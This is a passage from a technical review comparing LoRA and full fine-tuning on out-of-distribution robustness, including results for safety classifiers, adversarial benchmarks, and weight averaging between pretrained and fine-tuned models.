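
*Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2022) argued that many claims that PEFT matches full fine-tuning relied on a flawed evaluation method. Researchers often save several versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and report the best. According to Alderete and colleagues' summary, earlier papers often chose the checkpoint using the same data on which they reported the result.

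Choosing a checkpoint by its test score inflates that score. Suppose a model has 15 checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and the test has 400 examples. Each measured score will typically be off by about 2 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 15 would score about 83.5% on average, while a method with only one checkpoint would average 80%. (Checkpoints from the same run make many of the same mistakes, so the real bias is smaller.) *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning* instead chose checkpoints on separate data, followed the same procedure for both methods, and used 10 to 20 random seeds. LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. These are ID results, but they matter for robustness because OOD accuracy tends to rise and fall with ID accuracy.

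Alderete and colleagues designed their comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning around these problems. The task was to classify users' prompts to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. They used the Ettin encoder and the Ettin decoder, which have 400 million weights each and were pretrained on the same text. The encoder processes the whole prompt at once, while the decoder processes it from left to right and predicts the next word. Each model was trained on 29,095 prompts from the Aegis 2.0 dataset, and the ID test had 1,709 others. The researchers used 15 seeds for most versions and always scored the model at the end of training instead of choosing a checkpoint. LoRA trained about 8 million weights, a fiftieth of the total.

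They measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on safe prompts and accuracy on unsafe ones, so guessing scores 50%. With learning rates set in advance from earlier work, the encoder scored 84.6% after full fine-tuning and 82.6% with LoRA. They then tried six learning rates for each method on separate validation prompts, and both methods did best at a quarter of the preset rate. When they repeated the test at those rates, again with 15 seeds, LoRA scored slightly higher, at 84.4% against 84.1% for full fine-tuning.

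The lead disappeared mainly because the preset learning rate had worked poorly for LoRA. On the validation prompts, using the preset rate instead of the best one lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. At five times the preset rate, LoRA fell to 68.0% and full fine-tuning to 83.2%. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) also cites evidence that LoRA is more sensitive to its settings than full fine-tuning, especially to the learning rate. Researchers who take both rates from earlier work without a search are more likely to underestimate LoRA than full fine-tuning.

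A single run can be misleading. At the preset learning rates, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 7.5 points with one seed and tied it with another. The better learning rate also reduced LoRA's standard deviation between seeds from 2.0 points to 0.7.

### Results on unfamiliar prompts

Alderete and colleagues also tested the models on three other collections. WildJailbreak contains synthetic prompts, about three fifths of them rewritten in the style of attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards. ToxicChat contains prompts from real users, and is therefore the closest to a natural shift. OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that look harmful, and the measure is the percentage that a model wrongly flags as unsafe. The table gives averages over the seeds at the preset learning rates:

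| Model and what it learned to produce | Method | Aegis (ID) | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | Harmless prompts flagged (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, label from a new head | Full | 84.6 | 69.6 | 82.4 | 27.1 |
| | LoRA | 82.6 | 63.8 | 79.1 | 37.9 |
| Decoder, label from a new head | Full | 80.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 | 53.3 |
| | LoRA | 78.0 | 54.5 | 75.4 | 61.7 |
| Decoder, label as a word | Full | 81.3 | 57.7 | 77.8 | 45.7 |
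| | LoRA | 78.7 | 55.7 | 76.8 | 66.0 |
| Decoder, label and then a reason | Full | 82.6 | 68.7 | 86.3 | 34.2 |
| | LoRA | 82.7 | 69.0 | 84.5 | 29.1 |
| Prompted model with 8 billion weights | None | 76.8 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 2.6 |

When the models learned only the label, full fine-tuning did better than LoRA on every OOD test, the opposite of what the early studies found. For the encoder, full fine-tuning's 5.8-point lead on WildJailbreak is more than five times its standard error, so the choice of seeds is very unlikely to explain it. The lead on ToxicChat is a little over twice its standard error. The difference in false alarms is less certain, because LoRA's rate had a standard deviation of almost 20 points across seeds.

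However, Alderete and colleagues did not report OOD accuracy at the searched learning rates, so we don't know whether full fine-tuning would keep its OOD lead over a well-tuned LoRA. Its higher ID accuracy could account for much of the lead. A straight line fitted to the eight trained versions rises by about 2.6 points on WildJailbreak (OOD) for each point on Aegis (ID), so an ID lead of 2.1 points would predict an OOD lead of about 5.4. This estimate is rough because the line mixes encoders with decoders. Between the decoders that learned only the label, an ID lead of almost three points went with an OOD lead of only two.

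Which method does better can also depend on the type of shift. When the researchers put the Aegis test prompts in capital letters, full fine-tuning's lead on the encoder grew from 2.1 points to 6.3. On the decoder with a new head, its 2.8-point lead became a 2.9-point deficit, so a test on only one of these models could have favored either method.

Before training, the encoder scored 50.6% on WildJailbreak and the decoder 47.0%, both close to chance. All of the trained versions scored higher, so these results don't show that fine-tuning lowered OOD accuracy from where it started.

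### Training on a written reason

The decoder's training output affected OOD accuracy more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. In one version, the decoder learned to give its verdict and then a one-sentence reason. A larger model, Ministral 3 8B, wrote the reasons for the training prompts after seeing the human labels. With LoRA, adding the reason raised ID accuracy by 4.0 points and WildJailbreak accuracy by 13.3. With full fine-tuning, the gains were 1.3 and 11.0 points. When trained with reasons, the two methods had almost the same ID accuracy, and neither was consistently better on the OOD tests.

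The model outputs the label before the reason, so the reason can't affect how it classifies a new prompt. Training on reasons must help by changing what the model learns. Perhaps a model can predict the label from a shortcut, such as an alarming word, but has to recognize the request to predict a sentence describing it. This would fit the fall in false alarms on harmless prompts, from 66.0% to 29.1% with LoRA.

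Alderete and colleagues tested several explanations by replacing the reasons in LoRA's training data. A fixed, uninformative sentence of similar length gave no gain in ID accuracy, so the extra length alone did not help. Reasons taken from other prompts with the same label kept 60% of the gain, and reasons taken from any other prompts kept 42%. The content of the right reason therefore explains only part of the gain. The model soon memorized the fixed sentence but could never fully predict the mismatched reasons. The researchers suggest that LoRA may depend more than full fine-tuning on having something left to learn throughout training.

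Part of LoRA's 4.0-point gain from the reasons may also come from a poorly tuned baseline. The baseline, a decoder that wrote only a verdict, scored 1.7 points higher when trained at half the preset learning rate, which would reduce the gain to 2.3 points. The researchers did not retrain the version with reasons at the lower rate.

Ministral 3 8B, given instructions but no training on the task, scored lower than every trained model on Aegis but higher than all of them on WildJailbreak. It flagged 2.6% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and caught 94.7% of a separate set of toxic ones. The trained models could not have matched this by becoming more lenient. Those with a new head still flagged 11 to 33 times as many of the harmless prompts as Ministral when the researchers adjusted them to catch the same share of toxic ones. But Ministral is about twenty times larger, comes from another family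 and may have seen the test data in pretraining, so the comparison cannot show that fine-tuning caused the difference.

### Text altered to fool the model

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Within or Beyond?*, conclude that full fine-tuning is more robust than PEFT. Their main tests use adversarial text. They trained RoBERTa on several standard language tasks and tested it on AdvGLUE, which contains versions of those tasks' examples altered to mislead models. Besides LoRA and prefix tuning, they tested AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank of LoRA's matrices during training; IA3, which trains numbers that scale the model's internal activations; and BitFit, which trains only the constants added within each layer. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

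| Method | RoBERTa-base, ordinary | RoBERTa-base, altered | RoBERTa-large, ordinary | RoBERTa-large, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 88.7 | 36.6 | 91.4 | 55.4 |
| LoRA | 90.0 | 30.9 | 92.5 | 54.0 |
| AdaLoRA | 89.7 | 30.1 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| Prefix tuning | 86.9 | 34.7 | 91.4 | 55.3 |
| IA3 | 86.0 | 31.8 | 89.7 | 50.4 |
| BitFit | 86.8 | 28.2 | 90.8 | 52.0 |

Full fine-tuning has the highest average on altered text for both models. LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on ordinary text, so lower ordinary accuracy does not explain its lower scores on altered text. But the averages depend heavily on RTE, one of the six test sets. On RTE's altered examples, RoBERTa-base scored 41.8% with full fine-tuning and 22.2% with LoRA, which accounts for more than half of the gap between the two methods' averages for that model. Most of the RTE scores are multiples of 1/81, so the test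 probably has only 81 examples, which would give each score a standard error of about five points.

Without RTE, the ranking changes. For RoBERTa-base, prefix tuning averages 36.4%, full fine-tuning 35.5% and LoRA 32.6%. For RoBERTa-large, prefix tuning averages 53.0%, and full fine-tuning and LoRA both average 52.7%. LoRA still trails on the smaller model, but full fine-tuning no longer has a general advantage.

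The learning rate may also have affected the results. The paper lists rates from 0.00001 to 0.00003 for RoBERTa and no separate range for LoRA. In the search by Alderete and colleagues, the best rate for LoRA was ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues also tested the models on SQuAD passages with misleading text added. RoBERTa-base had an F1 of 79.2 after full fine-tuning and 77.3 with LoRA. But full fine-tuning also scored higher on the unaltered passages, 89.9 to 87.0, so the misleading text lowered the LoRA score slightly less. For OPT-13B, a much larger model that they trained on 1,000 examples, the scores on altered passages were 67.6 after full fine-tuning and 67.2 with LoRA.

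Other evidence on altered text, however, favors LoRA. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, cite a 2025 master's thesis by Ajinkya More that found LoRA more robust than full fine-tuning to noise and adversarial edits. They also trained models on inputs disturbed in the direction that most increases the error. With a small set of banking queries, this raised accuracy under three kinds of word-level noise by 17 to 19 points for LoRA, but by less than one point for full fine-tuning. It also raised LoRA's accuracy on clean queries by 23.6 points, which suggests that LoRA without this training had not learned the task well, so much of the improvement may not be about robustness.

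### Does a smaller set of solutions mean less robustness?

Liu and colleagues support their conclusion with a mathematical argument. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so it can produce any model that PEFT can, and many more. (This is clearly true of LoRA, but less clearly of adapters and prefixes, which add parts to the original model.) They infer that PEFT has less freedom to compensate for disturbances and must therefore be more sensitive to them.

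The inference does not follow, because a smaller set of solutions limits the best model a method could find, while robustness depends on the model that training finds. In the earlier example with praise in reviews and tweets, full fine-tuning could have reached the solution that was right on tweets, but only linear probing, with its smaller set of solutions, found it.

The experiments also fit the argument poorly. Liu and colleagues trained only the top layer of RoBERTa-base, then the top three, the top six and finally all the layers, so that each set of solutions contained the one before. Accuracy on AdvGLUE's altered text was 36.4%, 31.8%, 32.3% and 36.6%. The model with one trained layer was almost as robust as the model with all its layers trained, although its accuracy on ordinary text was 12 points lower. Raising LoRA's rank also enlarges the set of solutions, but ranks of 8, 16 and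 32 gave F1 scores of 77.3, 77.9 and 77.0 on the altered SQuAD passages. RoBERTa-large did much better on AdvGLUE with all its layers trained than with only some, but its accuracy did not rise steadily as more layers were trained.

The formal proof concerns a different situation. It represents a disturbance as a change ε in the gradient of the training loss, and then lets each method adjust its weights in response. For full fine-tuning the adjustment is

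Δθ = −H⁻¹(∇L + ε)

where ∇L is the original gradient and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. PEFT can respond only to the part of ε that lies within the directions it can train. This describes how well each method could retrain on altered data. On AdvGLUE, however, the weights are fixed when the model meets the altered text.

There is also a gap in the proof's last step. The theorem requires the following quantity to be positive, where ε⊥ is the part of the disturbance to which PEFT cannot respond:

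ε⊥ · ∇L − ½ ε⊥ᵀ H⁻¹ ε⊥

The proof shows only that the largest possible value of the total is positive. If ε⊥ points against the gradient, the first term is negative, and subtracting the second makes the total even more negative. The theorem therefore does not establish that PEFT is more sensitive to every disturbance.

Another reason Liu and colleagues give is that PEFT's weight changes cluster tightly around zero. They connect this narrow peak with earlier work that links sharpness to poor robustness. But in that work, sharpness means how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from a solution. A narrow spread of weight changes means that the model stayed close to its pretrained weights, which might even help robustness according to the feature-distortion theory.

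Even a reliable difference on adversarial text would be weak evidence about natural shifts. An attacker keeps the edits that make models fail, so scores can fall below chance, as they did on RTE, where guessing would give about 50%. Nobody selects tweets or medical articles this way. In image models, Taori and colleagues found almost no correlation between robustness to adversarial changes and robustness to natural shifts. In language, FreeLB trains models to withstand small adversarial perturbations, but Awadalla and colleagues saw no noticeable benefit from it on their 15 natural shifts. The adversarial results matter most for models that users are expected to attack, such as safety filters.

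### Why the early studies found larger gains

The larger comparisons did not repeat the experiment with the most striking result, in which Li and Liang had GPT-2 Medium describe unfamiliar topics. Awadalla and colleagues tested models on answering questions about a passage, and Alderete and colleagues tested them on choosing between two labels. PEFT might help more when a model has to write whole sentences, where it can get facts wrong in many ways. But chance or poor settings may explain part of Li and Liang's gain, which was much smaller with GPT-2 Large.

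Small numbers of test sets, such as the six that Lester and colleagues used for question answering, are another likely cause. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) trained models on one task and language and measured how their scores changed on others. In a small check, LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by only 0.04 percentage points on average. Yet they agreed on whether a score would rise or fall in only about 67% of cases. Someone who looked at only a few of these cases could easily have concluded that either method transfers better. (The check used the same training settings for both methods, so it may not show either at its best.)

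Even on one shift, training details can matter more than the choice of method. On the Amazon sentiment task, LoRA had higher OOD accuracy than full fine-tuning only when it started from a randomly initialized head.

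## Can averaging pretrained and fine-tuned weights recover lost accuracy?

Linear probing, PEFT and a better learning rate all change how training runs. Weight interpolation leaves training alone and mixes the finished model with the one it started from. If θ₀ stands for all the weights before fine-tuning and θ₁ for all the weights after it, the mixed model has the weights

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

where α is a number from 0 to 1. With α = 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.20 to 0.30 goes back to 0.25. The result is one model of the original size, so it costs no more to run, and trying another value of α requires no further training.

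### The original result on images

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed this procedure, which they call WiSE-FT, for CLIP. CLIP is an OpenAI model that learned to match images from the web with their captions. It can classify a photograph without any task training by checking which of several captions, one for each category, fits it best. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and then averaged the weights from before and after. They tested the models on five shifted versions of ImageNet, such as sketches and artistic renditions. The table gives accuracy in percent:

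| Model | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Full fine-tuning, averaged with α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| Training only the linear head | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| Training only the head, averaged with α = 0.5 | 83.7 | 75.9 |

Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the shifted sets by 4.8 points. Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights recovered all of that loss, added another 3.5 points, and slightly improved accuracy on ImageNet. On six further shifts, including satellite images and wildlife photographs, the averaged model beat the fine-tuned one by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lost at most 0.3 points on images like those used for fine-tuning.

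The last two rows suggest that averaging does more than undo feature distortion. Training only the head doesn't change the features, yet averaging still raised accuracy on the shifted sets by 3.3 points. When two models differ only in the head, averaging their weights is equivalent to averaging their scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that the original CLIP and the fine-tuned model made different mistakes. The original was more confident on the shifted images and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, so when they disagreed, the averaged prediction usually matched that of the better model for that kind of image.

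### When a straight path works

Averaging the weights of whole networks is riskier. Suppose a small network scores reviews with two units. The first responds to praise and adds to the score, and the second responds to complaints and subtracts from it. Another network has the same two units in the opposite order. Both networks score every review correctly. But in their average, each unit responds equally to praise and complaints, and the output weights of +1 and −1 average to zero, so every review gets a score of zero.

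Models that start from the same pretrained weights mostly avoid this problem, because their units begin in the same order and fine-tuning moves the weights only a little. For small movements, a model's scores change almost linearly with its weights:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

To the extent that this approximation holds, averaging the weights again has the same effect as averaging the scores. Researchers call two models linearly connected if the error stays low everywhere on the straight line between their weights.

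Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, mixed the weights of language models with and without a shared starting point. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 Large on positive sentences from film reviews and another on negative ones. Mixtures of the two wrote text of stable quality, and its tone moved smoothly from negative to positive as the weighting changed. They then trained a small model from scratch and mixed it with DistilGPT-2, which has the same architecture but was pretrained separately. These mixtures failed at basic language modelling, with less varied wording and worse grammar. The two models' weights also differed far more than DistilGPT-2's weights did before and after fine-tuning.

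However, starting from the same pretrained weights does not guarantee that accuracy stays high along the path between two fine-tuned models. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied copies of BERT that differed only in the initial weights of the new head and the order of the training examples. The models were trained on natural language inference and tested out of distribution on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes reliance on shortcuts. For example, a model that looks only at shared words will conclude that "the judge thanked the clerk" implies "the clerk thanked the judge". *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) had reported that accuracy on such pairs ranged from 5% to 55% across training runs, although the same models did about equally well on ordinary test data.

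Juneja and colleagues found two groups of fine-tuned models, one that relied on shared words and one that did better on HANS. Models within each group were linearly connected, but error on ordinary test data rose along the line between models from different groups. Averaging two fine-tuned classifiers can therefore produce a model worse than either, even on familiar text. Mixing models within the group that relied on shared words clearly lowered loss on HANS compared with the original models, but did not consistently improve accuracy.

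The results of averaging also depend on the fine-tuning method. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (Qin, Qian et al., 2022) found that performance stayed good along straight paths between fully fine-tuned T5-base models. It dropped sharply between models with adapters that started from different random values, although a curved path could avoid the drop. Averaging with the pretrained model is especially simple for LoRA. The fine-tuned matrix is W + BA, so the average is W + αBA, where α scales down the correction.

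LoRA models can also be mixed with each other. In *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024) combined the LoRA weight updates of Llama-2-7B models trained on opposite styles, such as formal and informal writing. The style changed smoothly as the mixing weight α went from 0 to 1, and the models broke down only when α was below about −1 or above about 2. These results concern style and fluency, not accuracy.

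### What averaging does in the example with two numbers

In the earlier example of praise in reviews and tweets, linear probing ended with a head of 2 and a weight of 0.6 on review praise, and full fine-tuning with 1.017 and 1.180. The weight on tweet praise stayed at 0.8. Mixing these two solutions gives the following predictions:

| α (share of the fine-tuned model) | Review praise (right answer 1.20) | Tweet praise (right answer 1.60) |
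|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| 0.25 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.34 | 1.21 |
| 0.75 | 1.31 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.81 |

Halfway between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, the prediction for tweets has recovered about half of what fine-tuning lost, but the prediction for reviews is worse. This happens because the averaged model multiplies an averaged head by an averaged feature weight, which does not give the average of the two models' predictions. The prediction for reviews is 1.2 + 0.57 × α(1 − α), which is too high except at α = 0 and α = 1. Averaging the two models' predictions instead would give 1.21 for tweets and leave reviews at exactly 1.20.

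Both solutions in the example are perfect on reviews, so a mixture can only match them or do worse. The example therefore cannot explain why averaging improved CLIP on ImageNet itself. A gain on familiar data requires two imperfect models that make different mistakes, as Wortsman and colleagues observed.

### A new head has no pretrained counterpart

CLIP could already classify the images before fine-tuning, but a pretrained BERT or RoBERTa with a new random head cannot classify anything. In the example, full fine-tuning started with a head of 0. Averaging the fine-tuned model with that starting point gives 0.45 for reviews and 0.41 for tweets, both further from the truth than before averaging. Keeping the fine-tuned head and averaging only the feature weights gives 0.91 for reviews and leaves tweets at 0.81, because fine-tuning never changed the weight on tweet praise. The head had become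 wrong for tweets, and there was no better head to average it with.

Researchers can get around this problem in several ways with language models. A model such as T5 or Llama can write its answer as text, so it needs no new head. A model such as RoBERTa can use its pretrained head to fill in a blank, as Raman and colleagues did. Researchers can also use LP-FT and average the models from its two stages.

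With RoBERTa, the probed model would often be weak, as it was on the Amazon sentiment task, but averaging it with the fine-tuned model may still help. CLIP's accuracy on the shifted satellite and wildlife images was below 30% before fine-tuning, yet averaging beat plain fine-tuning on them by 3.5 and 6.2 points.

### Averaging brings back other abilities

The clearest results on language models concern forgetting. In *LM-Cocktail*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-chat-7B separately on nine tasks, including news classification, question answering and paraphrase recognition. They averaged each fine-tuned model's weights equally with the original's, then tested the merged model on its fine-tuning task and 29 others. The table gives means over the nine models. These means are rough because different tasks are scored with different measures.

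| Tested on | Original Llama | Fine-tuned | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained task | 35.8 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| The other 29 tasks | 47.0 | 44.8 | 48.8 |

Averaging improved all nine models' scores on the tasks they were not fine-tuned on, and seven of them scored higher there than the original Llama. It also improved the score on the trained task for seven models. The main exception was MRPC, the paraphrase task, where accuracy fell from 85.8% to 73.8%. The original Llama scored only 31.9% on MRPC, close to what it would get by calling every pair different. But a poor original score did not always lead to a drop, since the averaged model slightly beat the fine-tuned one on a set of open questions where the original scored zero.

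Xiao and colleagues also tested on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects that was not one of the training tasks. A single model fine-tuned on all nine tasks together scored 32.9%, compared with 45.9% for the original model. Averaging the nine separate models with the original, with each model's share based on five sample questions per subject, raised the score to 48.0%. Both results concern abilities outside the training tasks, so they don't show what happens to sentiment accuracy when the text changes from reviews to tweets.

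Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give responses that a separate model, trained on human preferences, scores highly. As that score rose for OpenLLaMA-3B, its reading comprehension and translation got worse, a loss known as the alignment tax. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave a better combination of preference score and retained ability than nearly all the alternatives they tried. This is again evidence about retention, and the model had already learned to follow instructions before RLHF, so the average did not include a raw pretrained model.

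Their explanation resembles the one for CLIP. Suppose each model relies on n features, each of which fails with probability p on new data, and the two models share n₀ of them. In a simplified classifier, averaging helps more when the two models' tasks are similar than when they are unrelated, and the difference is

F((1 − p) √2 n / √(n + n₀)) − F((1 − p) √n)

where F is a function that rises with its input. If the models use the same features, n₀ = n and the difference is zero. If they share none, the first term becomes F((1 − p)√(2n)), as if one model had twice as many features to rely on. By this argument, averaging should help more with a new source of text for the same task than with unrelated tasks, which would be encouraging for OOD accuracy.

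Lin and colleagues tested this argument by averaging only part of the network. They expected different tasks to have more in common in the lower layers, which handle word meaning, among other things. Averaging only the lowest eight of 26 layers improved both the preference score and performance on the language tasks. They then chose separate averaging ratios for the lower, middle and upper layers. On Zephyr-7B-β, a larger model, this raised the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%.

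### Does it help on the trained task?

Several studies average two fine-tuned models, both of which have a trained head. Ninalga (2023), in *Cordyceps@LT-EDI*, trained one model to detect homophobic and transphobic comments in five languages, then trained a separate copy further on each language. Averaging the shared model with each copy hardly changed performance on the test set. The mean F1 over the languages was 0.929 for the averaged models, 0.929 for the copies and 0.927 for the shared model.

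In another experiment, Ninalga pooled the data and split it again at random ten times. The mixture averaged 0.91, compared with 0.73 for the copies and 0.75 for the shared model. Ninalga suggests that label proportions had shifted between training and test data and that averaging protects against this, but calls the evidence preliminary. Random splits, however, should keep those proportions roughly the same. It is also odd that the English models fell from 0.93 to below 0.6 while their mixture scored 0.94. Some other difference between the experiments may be responsible.

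In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) used averaging to reduce the errors that appear when a classifier is retrained on more data. The new version is more accurate overall but gets some inputs wrong that the old version got right. They trained RoBERTa on requests to virtual assistants and on news stories, continued training on a larger dataset, and averaged the old and new weights. This cut these errors by up to a factor of three without losing the new model's accuracy. Averaging can thus keep much of what an earlier model got right, but they tested this only on data from the same sources as the training data.

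*Model soups* (2022) extends the idea to many models fine-tuned from the same starting point, and reports that their average often outperforms the single model with the best validation score. In text classification, Schumann and colleagues found that averaging the weights of several new models reduced new errors as much as averaging their predicted probabilities, while requiring only one model to be run. When Xiao and colleagues added models trained on the eight other tasks to their mixture, the MRPC score recovered to 80.9%. The mean on other tasks also rose, from 48.8 to 53.5, but retention alone does not explain this gain, because the added models had trained on eight of those tasks.

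Qin and colleagues mixed the weights of two copies of T5-base fine-tuned for the same task, one on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and the other on Yelp reviews. As the mixture shifted toward the Yelp copy, performance rose almost steadily on Yelp and fell almost steadily on Rotten Tomatoes. They saw the same pattern with two natural language inference datasets. The mixtures were a compromise between the sources, without the gain on both that CLIP had shown. This compromise also requires labelled data from the second source, which someone worried about unfamiliar text usually lacks.

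In a newer test of mathematical reasoning, *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model solves a problem in one attempt and how often at least one of k attempts succeeds. Two models can have the same average success rate on single attempts but differ when given more. A model with a 50% chance on each of two problems will almost certainly solve both within ten attempts, while a model that always solves one and never the other gains nothing from extra attempts. As Dang and colleagues fine-tuned small Gemma and Qwen models on school mathematics, single-attempt success improved, but success over many attempts soon began to fall.

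An equal average of the final weights and the weights after the first pass over the training data improved both measures. On harder problems, the averaged Gemma model beat the final version by 5 to 7 percentage points when a vote or a scoring model chose among many answers. These tests used problems of the same kind as the training data. For an out-of-distribution test, Dang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on general mathematics, science and coding questions and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Averaging again improved both measures, but fine-tuning had already been raising the AIME score, so averaging added to a gain rather than recovering lost accuracy. The AIME is also a small test, with 30 problems a year.

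### Averaging compared with gentler training

For CLIP, averaging worked better than training less, which also keeps the weights closer to their starting point. Raising the learning rate from 0.0000001 to 0.00003 improved ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but lowered accuracy on the shifted sets by 8. Wortsman and colleagues avoided this trade-off by training at the high rate and then averaging. No learning rate, number of passes or penalty on weight changes that they tried did better than averaging with a well-chosen α. The only method that matched it was keeping a running average of the weights during training.

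Averaging also compared well with other methods in language models. Lin and colleagues tested it against stopping RLHF early, penalizing weight changes, and using LoRA. All of these preserved abilities, but they usually lowered the preference score more than averaging did. Adding pretraining text to the RLHF data beat averaging on reading comprehension but not on common-sense questions or translation, even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. Dang and colleagues found that stopping early kept the success rate over many attempts high but left the single-attempt rate lower, whereas averaging improved both.

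### Choosing α without labels from the new source

Accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to robustness. Two learning rates gave CLIP ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracies on the shifted sets differed by up to 8 points. Wortsman and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the weights equally (α = 0.5) when nothing is known about the new data. For full fine-tuning, this gave 76.9% on the shifted sets, compared with 77.4% for the best single α, chosen using those sets' labels. When they trained only the head, α = 0.5 matched the best α on the shifted sets but was 1.6 points below the best on ImageNet, so choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have given a different α.

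No single mixing weight α suits every model. Wortsman and colleagues report a good balance at α = 0.8 for an image model with different pretraining. Xiao and colleagues and Dang and colleagues mostly use 0.5, and Lin and colleagues recommend 0.2. In Lin and colleagues' formula, α is the weight given to the model after RLHF, so a value of 0.2 would undo four fifths of the change RLHF made. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that this value does not hurt the preference score.

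A cautious rule is to weight the average as far towards the pretrained model as possible without losing validation accuracy on familiar text. Schumann and colleagues judged their mixtures similarly, by how few new errors they made while matching the new model's accuracy. But the rule assumes that the pretrained model handles unfamiliar text better, which cannot be checked on familiar text. The assumption held for CLIP but not for T5-3B in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, where fine-tuning on Amazon reviews improved accuracy on tweets. Averaging might still help such a model if the two versions make different mistakes, but testing this would require at least a few labelled tweets.

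## Is a fine-tuned model less robust than the same model prompted without training?

The most literal test of erosion compares a fine-tuned model with the same model prompted before fine-tuning. The model must already be able to do the task from a prompt, because a model that can only guess has no robustness to lose.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with zero-shot prompting, where the prompt contains no solved examples, shows whether training lowered OOD accuracy. Comparing it with in-context learning, where the prompt contains solved examples but the weights stay the same, shows whether it works better to train on the examples or to put them in the prompt. Fine-tuning can do worse in this second comparison even if it improved the model.

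### Learning a shortcut from the training data

Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, compared RoBERTa-large before and after fine-tuning on natural language inference. They put a blank between the two sentences, and the model filled it with "yes", "maybe" or "no". They tested the model without training, then trained all its weights on up to 512 examples per label, reusing the pretrained head.

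They used two inference datasets, MNLI and SNLI, and the question pairs of QQP. For each they had a challenge set in which shared words are misleading, like the pair about the judge and the clerk in the previous section. The table gives medians over five samples of training data, as F1 for QQP and its challenge set PAWS and as accuracy for the rest:

| RoBERTa-large | MNLI | HANS (challenge) | SNLI | Scramble (challenge) | QQP | PAWS (challenge) |
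|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 51.1 | 62.6 | 49.7 | 64.7 | 35.4 | 51.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 84.3 | 54.8 | 88.1 | 50.1 | 82.1 | 29.6 |
| Full fine-tuning with a penalty | 82.7 | 60.2 | 87.6 | 55.4 | 81.5 | 37.1 |
| Only the top six layers trained | 76.5 | 61.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 | 78.6 | 35.6 |
| Full fine-tuning, new random head | 81.4 | 52.6 | 86.5 | 49.8 | 80.9 | 26.8 |

Fine-tuning raised scores on familiar text by 33 to 47 points but lowered scores on the challenge sets by 8 to 22, so robustness fell in absolute terms. On the HANS pairs with the most misleading overlap, the fine-tuned model almost always answered that the second sentence follows from the first. It was therefore right on nearly all the pairs where the second sentence does follow and on fewer than 10% of the others. The prompted model was not very good either, given that guessing would score 50% on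 HANS, so the ability lost in training was modest.

The penalty discourages the weights θᵢ from moving away from their pretrained values θᵢ\*:

loss = α × task loss + (1 − α) × (λ/2) × Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the weight on the task loss rises towards the end of training. The penalty restored 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS and about a third of the losses on the other two challenge sets, and it lowered scores on familiar text by at most 1.6 points. Freezing the lower layers worked less reliably, since it helped on HANS and PAWS but made the Scramble result worse.

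Utama and colleagues describe the damage as forgetting, and the success of the penalty fits that description. But the damage depended more on the number of training examples than on the number of passes over them, which suggests that the model learned shortcuts. The training sets contain few or no pairs in which shared words point to the wrong label, so each further example reinforces the model's reliance on shared words.

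### Giving both methods the same model and examples

By 2023, several papers had concluded that in-context learning is more robust than fine-tuning, but some of them compared very different models. Si and colleagues, for example, compared GPT-3, prompted with a few examples, to RoBERTa-large, trained on a full dataset. GPT-3 has about 500 times as many weights. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared both methods on the same seven OPT models, which have 125 million to 30 billion weights and were all pretrained on the same text. They gave each method 16 examples from MNLI or RTE, repeated this with ten different sets of examples, and tested the models on the HANS pairs with high word overlap.

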